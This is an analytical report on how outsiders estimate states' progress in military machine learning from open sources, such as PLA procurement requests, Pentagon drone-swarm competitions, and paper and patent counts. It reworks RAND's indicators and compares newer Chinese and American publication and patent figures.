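# Measuring how states develop military machine learning from open sources

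## What outsiders try to measure, and what they can see

Military machine learning is software that learns from data and that armed forces build, buy or use, for anything from ordering spare parts to identifying a tank in a drone's video. Governments keep much of this work secret, so outsiders judge a state's progress from open sources. These are information the public can lawfully obtain, such as research papers, patents, tenders, budgets, official writing, satellite images and footage from the front. Analysts use these sources to build indicators. An indicator is something countable, such as patents, that stands in for something analysts cannot observe directly, such as the strength of an army's software. China and the United States attract most of the attention, and readers usually want to know which is ahead.

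### One request, several readings

In 2023 or 2024 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked suppliers for a system that would control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found the document among more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (RFPs), which are published descriptions of what a buyer wants suppliers to offer. This one seems to describe a controller for a drone swarm. It is evidence that the PLA wanted such a system, but a newspaper could easily report that China has one, or nearly has one.

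The plainest reading is that the PLA lacked such a controller, since buyers mostly ask for what they don't have. But it may already have had one and wanted a better one or a second supplier, or an institute inside the PLA may have wanted a cheap experiment. Probasco and colleagues suspect that many requests in the set were for such experiments, because most had small budgets and many set deadlines of three to six months. The 80 aircraft may not even have been meant to act as a swarm, since software that assigned routes to 80 separate aircraft would also fit the short description in the paper. Readers cannot check the original request, because the requests have since disappeared from the web and Probasco and colleagues left out citations to protect sensitive documents. They do not know whether any supplier delivered a working system.

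The Pentagon published a similar but far more detailed request on 13 January 2026, when it opened a competition for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) lists up to $100 million in awards, a series of sprints in which failing firms drop out, and immediate follow-on contracts for firms that perform. Companies had twelve days to enter. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to give orders in plain English, instead of needing a specially trained pilot for each drone or robot boat. DroneDJ (2026) described five phases, beginning with code alone and ending with live demonstrations.

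Ten months later the results were still not public. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the department announced it had advanced the programme and would release results when the challenge was complete. An outsider therefore knows what the Americans wanted and roughly what they would pay, but not whether they got it. In March a second Pentagon office, the CDAO, had invited five-page papers on the command and control of autonomous systems (*Swarm Forge Prototype Project*, 2026). The second request might reflect urgency, a lack of coordination between the offices, or simply two different jobs.

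China made its request first and America offered $100 million, but neither fact shows which country is ahead. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a study of Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024, judges that China had largely lagged behind the leading military powers in swarm research and meant to speed up, partly because of the threat it saw in American drones. If so, the earlier request came from the country that was trying to catch up. This is probably the best reading available, but it rests on evidence from outside the request.

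### Learning, automation and autonomy

Some of the confusion is over three terms. Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers give a program many examples, such as labelled pictures of vehicles, instead of writing out rules. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Automation means that a machine carries out a procedure somebody fixed in advance. Autonomy concerns how work is divided between machine and person. A system is autonomous to the degree that it chooses its own actions, without further human instruction, in circumstances nobody fully specified.

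A drone light show is automation, though people watching from the ground may not be able to tell it from a true swarm. The aircraft in a show typically fly pre-programmed routes under central control, as DroneDJ explains, whereas members of a swarm have to share information and adapt.

A small attack drone can combine automation, machine learning and autonomy. Its flight controller holds it level by a fixed formula, which is automation. A module trained on images recognises a truck, which is machine learning. If jamming then cuts the link to the pilot, the drone carries on towards the truck the pilot had already chosen, and for those few seconds it has a narrow kind of autonomy. Engineers call this terminal guidance, and it does not require machine learning, since an older seeker can do it by following a hot engine. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S.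 Military*, points out that American weapons had terminal guidance, automatic target recognition and backup navigation decades before modern AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, thinks the biggest change is the scale and price at which armies now use them.

Official definitions do not depend on the method either. A Department of Defense directive of November 2012, reported by FAS at the time, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that the directive's categories rest mainly on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology, and that international forums have no agreed definition. The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, also covers guided munitions "capable of automated target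 selection", so the rule on autonomy also uses the vocabulary of automation. A writer for Just Security complains that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons.

Someone who counts autonomous weapons by the American definition will include a missile that runs on hand-written rules and leave out trained software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) objects that existing frameworks do not separate the growing number of deployed weapons that use machine learning from conventional autonomous ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon in its own right. The American definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum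 of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

Analysts also differ on which uses of military AI to include, so two of them could get quite different totals from the same budget. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) leaves out logistics, health services and personnel management because these raise different legal concerns. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, includes logistics and training in its list of military AI tasks.

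Sometimes nobody can tell whether an item involves AI. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether "algorithm" in some PLA requests about satellites meant an AI technique or plain orbital mechanics, and they chose to include the doubtful cases. In *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) list a Russian program called Groza among the products of an AI-driven arms race. Groza works out ranges and firing calculations, which a program can do with textbook ballistics.

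### From research to effect

The path from a laboratory result to a change in a war has six stages: research, prototype, purchase, fielding (issuing a system to operational units), use in combat, and effect on outcomes. The delays in the table are rough estimates, and secrecy can extend any of them indefinitely.

| Link | Public traces | When they usually appear |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Papers, patents, conference talks | Months after the work for a paper; about 18 months after filing for a patent application |
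| Prototype | Requests for proposals, competition rules, test footage, trade-fair displays | Requests come before the work starts; results come months later or never |
| Purchase | Award notices, budget lines, company announcements | Days to months after the decision, where the state publishes at all |
| Fielding | Unit news, training material, photographs from exercises | Months to years, often by accident |
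| Use in combat | Footage, wreckage, remarks by officials and soldiers | Hours for footage; months for an account of what the software did |
| Effect on outcomes | Strike and loss statistics, inquiries, histories | Years, with the cause still in dispute |

Requests are evidence of demand, and they are useful largely because they appear unusually early. Purchases leave firmer evidence, at least for hardware. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported the winners of a Pentagon drone competition in the week they were announced, along with a plan to buy about 60,000 drones from them. That purchase was still only planned, and even delivered drones may be stored rather than used.

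Comparing the number of requests with the number of awards doesn't show what share of requests led to contracts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University centre behind the study of PLA requests, has also examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, a figure that appears alongside CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*. Dividing 2,857 by the 9,000 requests gives a little under a third, but this is not a success rate, because the two collections contain different kinds of document.

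The links also don't always come in order. A typical military purchase has six phases, from assessing a need to reviewing the result, and for big hardware an observer can see them happen in sequence. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, for example, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Goussac and Boulanin explain that with AI software the phases often overlap and repeat. According to Steckler, some American firms whose products struggled early in Ukraine recovered by developing and testing on the battlefield. Combat use came in the middle of development in those cases, so an analyst who waits for development to finish before looking for use will miss when it began.

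Many projects stop between prototype and fielding. Steckler sorts the obstacles in the American case into eight groups, including technical limits, culture, bureaucracy and testing. One technical limit is that the best object-detection models that fit on a small device perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. An analyst who applies an accuracy figure from a research paper to a drone will therefore overstate the drone's accuracy. The institutional obstacles are harder to quantify. For comparison, Steckler notes that the US Army began developing a replacement for its fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025.

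Evidence is weakest for the last link, from use to effect. The Maven Smart System, American software that helps find and process targets, is the most instructive case because some figures exist. A US intelligence official said that targeting processes rose from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 after the language model Claude was added. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, or about 340 a day. The two daily figures may not count the same thing, but the gap raises the possibility that something other than processing speed set the pace of the strikes. Steckler judges that faster and larger strikes did not bring strategic success, much as bomb tonnage was a poor measure of success in Vietnam. The strikes might have achieved even less without the software, but nobody can observe how the war would have gone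 without it, so the software's effect remains a matter of argument even when its use is public.

### Five questions inside "who is ahead"

People who ask who is ahead may be asking about research capacity (the ability to produce new methods and good models), intent (what leaders and planners want), spending, fielded systems (what units have), or military advantage (what those systems gain against a particular opponent). A state can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

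The United States leads in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Probasco and colleagues agree, but warn that this does not mean the American military will beat the PLA at deployment. Political scientists have theories that could explain why. Michael Horowitz argues that adoption depends on organisational change as well as money, and Jeffrey Ding argues that the capacity to spread a technology through a country matters more for advantage than inventing it. If they are right, research indicators measure the most visible but least decisive factor, although a country would have nothing to spread without research.

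Open sources contain thousands of Chinese requests, some very specific, that leave little doubt about what the PLA wants, but they offer much less evidence of what it has fielded. Grantland and colleagues quote an older Brookings Institution paper by Elsa Kania, who wrote that the maturity of China's capabilities "cannot be assessed with high confidence". The same student authors nonetheless call swarm technology an apparent strength of Chinese military AI, while CNA's analysts describe swarm research as an area where China has particularly lagged. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the students cite reports of Chinese engineers training AI to coordinate drones, which is evidence of activity, while CNA's analysts compare China with other powers. CNA's judgement is the relevant one for assessing who leads, since a country can be very active and still be behind.

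In France, the visible part is money and organisation. The country set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and has announced plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. Grantland and colleagues also record a €50 million contract for Airbus to put AI into military information and weapons systems. Adding the two figures together would be a mistake, because the contract is a commitment to one supplier and the €2 billion is a plan. Neither figure measures how much AI French units use.

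Ukraine is close to the reverse. It would not rank near the top for frontier research, yet its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says its forces use AI "virtually everywhere", though he adds that it can make mistakes. The Ukrainian start-up The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. However, the strikes remain imprecise, and every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot. The head of The Fourth Law has called the state of swarming "overstated", which carries some weight because he has a commercial interest in promoting drone autonomy.

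### Why missiles are easier to count than software

A ballistic missile needs a factory, a launcher and a crew, and each additional missile takes more money and space. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines in port. In the late 1950s, American estimates of Soviet long-range missiles were far too high, but satellite photographs had largely corrected them by 1961 because there was a definite number of large objects to find.

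There is no such number for software. An army that has a program for recognising vehicles can load it onto ten drones or ten thousand at almost no extra cost, so the number of copies is a poor measure of effort or wealth. Harper's figure of 60,000 is a count of aircraft, and it doesn't show how many will carry trained software or how good that software will be.

Software also changes through updates, while a missile's range stays roughly the same until someone builds a different missile. Adding Claude to Maven multiplied the daily figure by five, according to the official, and required no new aircraft or missile. An outside estimate from the month before would have been wrong by that factor a month later, and no photograph would have revealed the change.

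Military machine learning often runs on civilian hardware. Observers have documented Nvidia's Jetson processors, small computers that also run commercial robots, in both Russian and Ukrainian drones. Russia gets them through grey-market suppliers. Because these parts are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, a shipment of them is weak evidence of either.

A drone with a trained recogniser looks the same from outside as one without, and there may be no separate item to look for. Goussac and Boulanin write that AI is usually an enabling technology, which can arrive within a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that serves several systems, and that a single weapon may contain several AI components. An analyst could defensibly count the weapon once, each component, or the shared program, but each method produces a different ranking of states.

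Official announcements can help outsiders list a state's military machine learning projects, but such a list is seldom close to a complete inventory. For example, the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) published *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, which names a software project, the office in charge and the participating regional commands.

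Performance is also hidden from outsiders. An engineer can estimate a missile's range from its size and fuel, but cannot tell from a camera's casing how often its software mistakes a plywood decoy for a gun. Performance also depends on the enemy, and a recogniser that works in spring may fail by autumn because the other side has learned how to fool it. Steckler recounts that US Marines once tricked an AI surveillance camera by getting into cardboard boxes and posing as trees. The PLA is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare".

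Aircraft, processors, trained operators and usable data can be easier to observe than the software itself, because they cannot be copied as freely. American officials have been quite frank about their data. One Army project manager said in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy technologist said the fleet captured only tiny percentages of the data its warships produce. Such remarks are more useful than another model announcement for judging what a military can field, since one that cannot collect its own data will have trouble adapting any model to its needs.

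### Who does this work, and for what decisions

Defence ministries track military machine learning with secret sources as well as open ones, and publish what they choose. The Pentagon, for example, sends Congress an annual report on China's military. The Congressional Research Service writes for American legislators. University centres such as CSET build large document collections. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which published Goussac and Boulanin's study, has analysed open sources for policymakers and the public since it was founded in 1966. Journalists at specialist outlets such as Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop follow contracts and competitions week by week, and academic work often builds on their reporting.

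These studies inform different decisions. Probasco and colleagues use the PLA's requests to argue against relaxing American export controls on advanced chips, and for investment in deception and counter-sensing. Steckler's assessment leads to advice on hiring, testing and procurement inside the Pentagon. UNIDIR commissioned the student study to inform future international frameworks. Some decisions require more accurate evidence than others. A navy deciding whether to invest in decoys can reasonably act on a PLA request for ship-tracking software, even if no supplier delivered it, because the decoys may be worth having anyway. But a government checking whether a rival has kept an agreement needs evidence of what the rival has fielded.

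## Counting papers and patents

Public evidence is most plentiful at the research stage. Most papers and patents carry a date, a name and an address, so analysts can sort them by country and count them. The US Department of Defense asked the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for a quick way to do this from open sources. Schmid supplied one in 2021 in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*. The method suits almost any field, and Schmid tried it on AI and machine learning in nine countries chosen by the sponsor: China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

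Schmid printed the search terms, formulas and most of the totals, so readers can redo the calculations. This is worth doing because one of the four measures has a misleading name.

### Search terms and formulas

An analyst first has to decide what counts as AI. To find papers, Schmid searched Web of Science, a database of more than 90 million records, for just two phrases, "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence". Removing editorials, book reviews and similar items left 40,988 articles from 2017 and 2018. To find patents, Schmid combined patent-office classification codes with dozens of terms, such as "deep-learn*" and "ant-colony", and found 48,981.

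The first search is much narrower than the second. It misses articles on neural networks that use neither phrase, while the second includes patents that mention "map-reduce", a way of splitting a large data job among many computers that need not involve learning. Search words can also favour one country. In a side study of patents on AI and cybersecurity from 2010 to 2019, searching for "malware" found 66 American patents and 13 Chinese ones, but searching for "Trojan horse", a kind of malware, found 3 American and 21 Chinese. Schmid warns that such gaps may come from inventors' choice of words rather than from what they invented.

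The first measure counts influential papers:

> High-impact papers = a country's papers in a given year with more citations than the worldwide top-tenth cutoff for that year

Schmid counts only a country's AI papers that rank in the world's top tenth for their year by citations (references from later papers), because cash rewards for publishing appear to have produced a glut of weak papers in China. In 2015, for example, German organisations published 1,060 AI papers. A paper from that year needed more than 18 citations by August 2019 to be in the top tenth. Of the German papers, 210 met that threshold, so Germany scored 210.

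The second measure concerns collaboration:

> Network density = observed ties ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Density is the number of ties divided by the number of possible pairs, n(n − 1)/2, where n is the number of organisations that publish and a tie is a collaboration between two of them on an article. Four universities could form six pairs, so three ties among them would give a density of 50 percent. Schmid includes density because research teams tend to produce more influential work than people working alone.

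Patents get a correction for quality:

> Quality-adjusted patents = patents in a given year × (the country's average family size that year ÷ the world's average family size that year)

A patent family is the set of filings for one invention in different countries, and Schmid measures its size by the number of countries. Filing abroad costs money and the application may be refused, so owners are less likely to do it for a weak invention. If a country's inventors mostly file at home, its patent total is multiplied by a factor below one.

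The last measure is a simple sum:

> Organisational capacity = organisations with at least one patent + organisations with at least one paper

An organisation with both papers and patents counts twice. A laboratory with a thousand researchers adds no more to the total than a college that published one paper.

### Redoing the sums for 2017 and 2018

Schmid reports the four results separately because any weighting would affect the ranking. The table covers five of the nine countries, and its last column gives the total for both kinds of organisation.

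| Country | Articles | High-impact articles | Collaboration ties | Patents, raw | Patents, adjusted | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13,000 | 2,005 | 173,624 | 3,442 | 5,091 | 5,543 |
| China | 6,590 | 1,033 | 108,316 | 18,646 | 14,875 | 4,726 |
| United Kingdom | 2,701 | 600 | 128,540 | 80 | 140 | 1,024 |
| India | 2,805 | 372 | 63,890 | 59 | 123 | 2,341 |
| Russia | 688 | 52 | 86,460 | 5 | 4 | 553 |

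The United States came first on every measure except patents, and Schmid concluded that there was a strong case for calling it the global leader. These results are now out of date, but they are a good illustration of how the method works in practice.

China had 18,646 patents to the United States' 3,442, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Adjusting for quality changed the counts to 14,875 and 5,091, or 2.9 to 1, which cut the ratio by almost half. The average family sizes in Schmid's table, 1.1 for China and 2.3 for the United States, give a different adjusted ratio. The world average cancels out when one country is divided by the other, which leaves 5.4 × 1.1 ÷ 2.3, or about 2.6 to 1.

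Rounding explains only part of the difference. Even if China's true average were 1.15 and America's 2.25, the ratio would reach only 2.8. The more likely reason is that the formula works year by year, while the table shows one average for both years. For example, two countries would look identical in the table if each had 100 patents over the two years and an average family size of 2 in each year. But if the world average fell from 2 in the first year to 1 in the second, a country with 90 of its patents in the first year would score 90 + 20 = 110, while a country with 90 in the second year would score 10 + 180 = 190.

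A more serious problem is that the network densities rank countries by their raw number of ties, which will usually be higher for a big research system. Schmid divides every country's ties by the same number, which cannot change their order. That number is 631,492,491, the count of possible pairs among 35,539 organisations. (A note describes them as organisations with patents, probably by mistake, since the formula calls for publishing organisations and the nine countries had only about 2,200 patent holders between them.) Dividing by it reproduces all nine published densities, from 0.027 percent for the United States to 0.005 percent for Japan.

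An ordinary density would divide each country's ties by the number it could have. A rough test is to use the number of each country's own publishing organisations in the formula. The United States then scores about 1 percent, China 2, the United Kingdom 25 and Russia 57, and the United States falls from first of the nine countries to last. These figures aren't proper densities either, because the ties include foreign partners, but they show that America's first place is poor evidence of an unusually well-connected research community. Russia also has an oddly high 126 ties per article, against 13 for the United States. A few very large collaborations might explain this, since a single article by 200 organisations contains 19,900 pairs.

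The count of high-impact papers also depends on size more than its name suggests. About 15.4 percent of American articles made the top tenth, and 15.7 percent of Chinese ones did. By this standard the average quality was the same, and America had twice as many high-impact papers because it had twice as many papers. (Germany's entry needs care as well. The chart gives it 191 high-impact papers, fewer than Japan or France, yet the final ranking places it above both.)

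America ranks first on three of the four measures largely because its organisations published about twice as many articles containing one of two English phrases in those two years. Schmid acknowledges that the measures are not independent of one another, but ranking first on three of them is still weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Newer counts, and why they disagree

China now produces more AI publications than Europe, India or the United States. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024, of which China had 17.8 percent, Europe 11.1, India 7.6 and the United States 7.3. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China's share at nearly 36 percent in 2025, about double the Stanford figure. Both used OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly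 records, so the choice of database does not explain the gap.

Most of the gap between Stanford HAI's and Hung's estimates of China's share of AI papers seems to come from papers with no usable address. Stanford HAI includes these in its total, where they made up 39.3 percent of publications in 2024. Excluding them raises China's share from 17.8 to about 29 percent. Hung's shares cover only papers with a known affiliation, which is about half of the AI papers in OpenAlex. Differences in the year, the definition of AI and the treatment of joint papers may account for the rest of the gap. Stanford HAI gives each country on a paper one full count. In Hung's data, a paper with four authors at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French institution counts as four-sixths of a paper for the United States and one-sixth each for China and France. Both shares are defensible,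 but the claim that China writes a third of the world's AI papers is true only if the papers without addresses resemble the rest, which nobody knows.

The United States still led China in 2024, with authors on 46 of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers against China's 41. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 33. Hung, who looks beyond the top 100 papers, finds that China has recently held the largest share of high-impact work. An updated version of Schmid's first measure would probably put China first.

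The patent totals are further apart. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, of which 97,990 were Chinese and 15,920 American, a ratio of 6.2 to 1. (The chapter's text gives the American figure as 15,290, apparently with two digits swapped.) *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts 183,302 grants in China and 48,197 in the United States for 2023, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. Its total for the two countries is nearly twice the worldwide total that Stanford's figures imply for that year.

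The explanation is probably in how each group decides that a patent concerns AI. Patent offices have no official category for AI, so researchers train software to recognise such patents. They judge the software by its precision, the share of flagged patents that really concern AI, and its recall, the share of real AI patents that it flags. Fang and colleagues report that the US patent office's own classifier had a precision of 40.5 percent and a recall of 37.5 percent. In a set containing 1,000 real AI patents, it would flag about 926 patents, of which only 375 would be correct. The total would be close to the true count, but most of the flagged patents would be wrong, and anyone using the list to see which firms or fields were growing could be badly misled.

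Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on hand-labelled patents, and it reached 97.0 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall on labelled patents held back for testing. This is a great improvement, but precision depends on how common AI patents are. Suppose a classifier with that recall wrongly flags one in a hundred non-AI patents. Its precision is 99 percent if half of all patents concern AI, but 83 percent if only one in twenty does. Fang and colleagues count a fifth of all patents in both countries as AI, which implies a generous definition. The check on the Chinese figures is also less direct. Fang and colleagues showed that the Chinese patents their model flags tend to cite American AI patents and share their vocabulary, which is reassuring but does not give an error rate.

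Studies differ in how they assign patents to countries. Schmid assigned each patent to its owner's country, CSET assigns each patent family to the office where the inventor filed first, and Fang and colleagues compare grants by the Chinese and American patent offices. CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* notes that about half of the patent applications filed in the United States come from overseas, so the 48,197 American grants probably include a good many to foreign firms. The rule used could change the ratio between China and the United States considerably, so a ratio quoted without it is incomplete.

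### Delay, subsidies and citations at home

Citations take years to build up. When Schmid counted them, 48 percent of the articles from 2017 and 2018 had none, and an article needed seven to reach the top tenth. Schmid describes a separate cutoff for each year, but the published distribution pools the two years and shows only one. If the scores used that single cutoff, a paper from December 2018 had eight months to reach it, while a paper from January 2017 had more than two and a half years. That would lower the score of any country whose output was growing quickly, as China's was.

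Patent data lag even further behind. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's figures, was last updated in April 2026 but ends in 2021 because some offices take years to publish new filings. Schmid ended the cybersecurity series at 2017 because the patent database was incomplete for 2018, but included 2018 patents from the same database in the main comparison with China. Even after a patent is published, it usually takes another two or three years to receive its first citation, according to Stanford HAI.

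Government subsidies can also inflate patent counts by making it worthwhile to patent inventions that nobody expects to use. Schmid draws on research into subsidies for Chinese university patents, and on a finding that American patents receive on average 2.25 times as many citations as Chinese ones. Weighting by family size is a sensible response, provided the subsidies do not also pay for foreign filings. But it applies the same discount to every Chinese patent in a given year, regardless of quality. A firm with a huge home market may also have little reason to file a valuable invention abroad, and an arms maker may be unwilling or forbidden to do so.

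Fang and colleagues dispute the view that China's state-sector patents are mostly worthless. They find that private Chinese firms are more likely to cite patents from universities and state-owned enterprises than patents from other private firms, whereas American university patents get most of their citations from other academic institutions. This is decent evidence that some of the Chinese patents are useful, but it does not show that the typical one is. In Stanford's data, 44 percent of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 19 percent of American ones. Subsidies could easily have produced many worthless patents alongside the useful ones, which would fit both findings.

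Citation counts are also biased, because researchers tend to cite their compatriots. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) estimated how many domestic citations to expect from a country's size and treated any excess as home bias. China had the largest home bias of any major country in nearly every field they examined. After correcting for this, they rank China fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Their ranking covers all of science, so China's rank in AI could be different. But neither Schmid's cutoff nor Stanford's top 100 corrects for home bias, so China's recent gains in highly cited AI papers may be somewhat smaller than they look.

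Studies of patent citations disagree even about the direction of influence. Stanford HAI finds that American filings often cite Chinese AI patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more heavily on American work than Americans do on Chinese work. Part of the disagreement may arise because there are far more Chinese patents to cite, and Fang and colleagues adjust for the size of each group in at least some of their comparisons. Until someone reconciles the two findings, patent citations are weak evidence of which country is learning from the other.

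### Research that never reaches a database

Many Chinese researchers publish in Chinese, and the main Western counts now leave out most of that work. In 2022 CSET's tracker still drew on China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database. *Documentation*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), explains that Chinese policies have since made such data difficult to get, and that ETO's research almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract. Our World in Data's public series has narrowed too. *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described the data as covering English and Chinese, but the April 2026 version, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), covers English only. Someone who compares numbers downloaded six months apart could mistake a change in coverage for a change in Chinese research.

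Leaving out Chinese-language papers lowers China's total, but if Chinese researchers send their best work to international journals, it also raises the average quality of the papers counted. This may partly explain Schmid's finding of equal shares in the top tenth.

In the United States, by contrast, research is disappearing from view because companies publish less of what they know. Stanford HAI attributes 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 to industry, but only six of the 100 from 2024. Over the same period, companies came to dominate AI development, and in 2025 they produced more than 90 percent of the models that the research group Epoch AI considers notable. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code. Hung suggests that America's share of publications is falling partly because researchers are moving from universities to company laboratories,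 whose output is less likely to appear in OpenAlex.

Under Schmid's formulas, a company that makes a breakthrough and keeps it secret scores the same as a company that does nothing. Secrecy has not grown equally among firms in every country, and the United States has more of the leading developers, with 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30. Publication counts therefore probably understate America's position by more than they did in 2018, though nobody can say by how much without knowing what went unpublished.

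### Research standing and military strength

Schmid set out to measure how well a country advances a field, and deliberately left out technology that a country buys, copies, steals or receives from an ally. Schmid acknowledges this as a real limitation for weapons and points to the spread of atomic bombs and rockets after the Second World War, which several states acquired without leading the research.

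Among the nine countries, Russia shows most clearly why these scores are a poor forecast of military use. It came last on three of the four measures, with 52 high-impact papers and five patents in two years. Yet Russian drones have carried grey-market Jetson processors, and much of the software that runs on such hardware is free to download. A country can do a lot with other people's research if it has engineers who can adapt it and an urgent wartime need. Ukraine has shown this as clearly as any country, but it was not on the sponsor's list.

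A high count is just as hard to interpret, because most AI patents concern civilian products and national totals often reflect national industries. Stanford HAI reports, for instance, that Denmark's AI patents cluster in energy and wind power. Chinese patents on computer vision, which can be used for target recognition, have risen sharply since 2022, but Fang and colleagues connect the rise with surveillance, self-driving vehicles and factories. Some of that work would no doubt be useful to the PLA, but a patent count cannot show whether the PLA has used any of it.

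Military research is also the least likely to appear in these databases. Schmid notes that some patents and papers on AI and cybersecurity are probably classified, and warns that the method may fail in fields where researchers keep much of their progress secret. ETO says that military research may never be written up in open sources, and advises against using its publication data alone to decide which countries are "ahead" or "behind". The counts are best read as rough evidence of the pool of people and ideas that a country's armed forces could draw on. To learn whether they do draw on it, an analyst has to find out who wrote and funded individual papers.

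## Telling military research from civilian research

Analysts decide whether a paper or patent is military by asking who wrote it, who paid for it or what it is about. These tests often give different answers, and the choice of test can double a country's total. Any of them can lead to false positives (civilian work classified as military) or false negatives (military work that is missed).

### Who wrote it

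The affiliation test relies on the employers that authors name on their papers. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the PLA, the armed police and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the ordinary police. It found about 55,000 AI papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author from these bodies. Only 3,734, or 7 percent, appeared outside China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a database to which Western trackers have since largely lost access. An analyst using only international databases would have missed nearly all of this research.

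About 12 percent of the papers had authors at hospitals or other clearly medical organisations. Chinese military hospitals also treat civilians, so a program from one of them that reads ordinary chest scans would be a false positive. A program for treating wounded soldiers would count as military if medical support is considered a military use.

Military research mistaken for civilian research is harder to notice than the reverse. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* gives the civilian-sounding Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute as another name for a PLA university. According to ASPI, an Australian research institute, the PLA sent more than 2,500 scientists to universities abroad between 2007 and 2017, some under civilian cover. A supplement to the Murdick study by CSET found few AI papers from the Strategic Support Force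 and the Equipment Development Department, two bodies that supposedly drive the PLA's AI work. It suggested that their staff may publish under other affiliations or do classified work.

The biggest decision is whether to count research from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities under China's industry ministry that work closely with the PLA, as military. The supplement counts 7,583 AI papers from them in 2018. Murdick and colleagues' growth figures imply roughly 7,000 from the security forces that year, so adding the Seven Sons would about double the total, before removing joint papers. But their students are mostly civilians with no duty to join the military, and much of the extra research would be civilian too.

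Lists of defence-linked universities don't reliably settle such cases. The best-known is ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker. The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* describes more than 180 entries, including nearly 100 civilian universities and 50 PLA institutions. Each institution gets a risk level from low to very high, based on such things as defence laboratories and who supervises it. ASPI says the ratings are "not a blacklist", and they don't make good labels for papers either. The tracker puts Peking University in the category "Civilian" but rates its risk as high, so whether an analyst counts its papers as military depends on which of the two they use. Most profiles are now behind a paywall, which makes that choice harder for readers to check.

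The Department of War's list covers 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. It is meant to keep Pentagon research money away from risky partners, so it includes a Russian marine biology centre and Moscow's Higher School of Economics. According to the University of Illinois, the July 2026 update added more than 25 institutions, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at that university used answers from OpenAI's o1 model to train a Chinese model. Anyone who classifies papers by the American list would have counted that paper as civilian until July 2026 and as defence-linked afterwards.

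### Who paid for it

The funding test checks a paper's acknowledgements for military sponsors. It identifies military work at civilian universities, which matters most in the United States. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports, for instance, that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Department of Defense. If the university's papers were funded in the same proportion, the test would classify about two-fifths of them as military, including some theorems with no military use.

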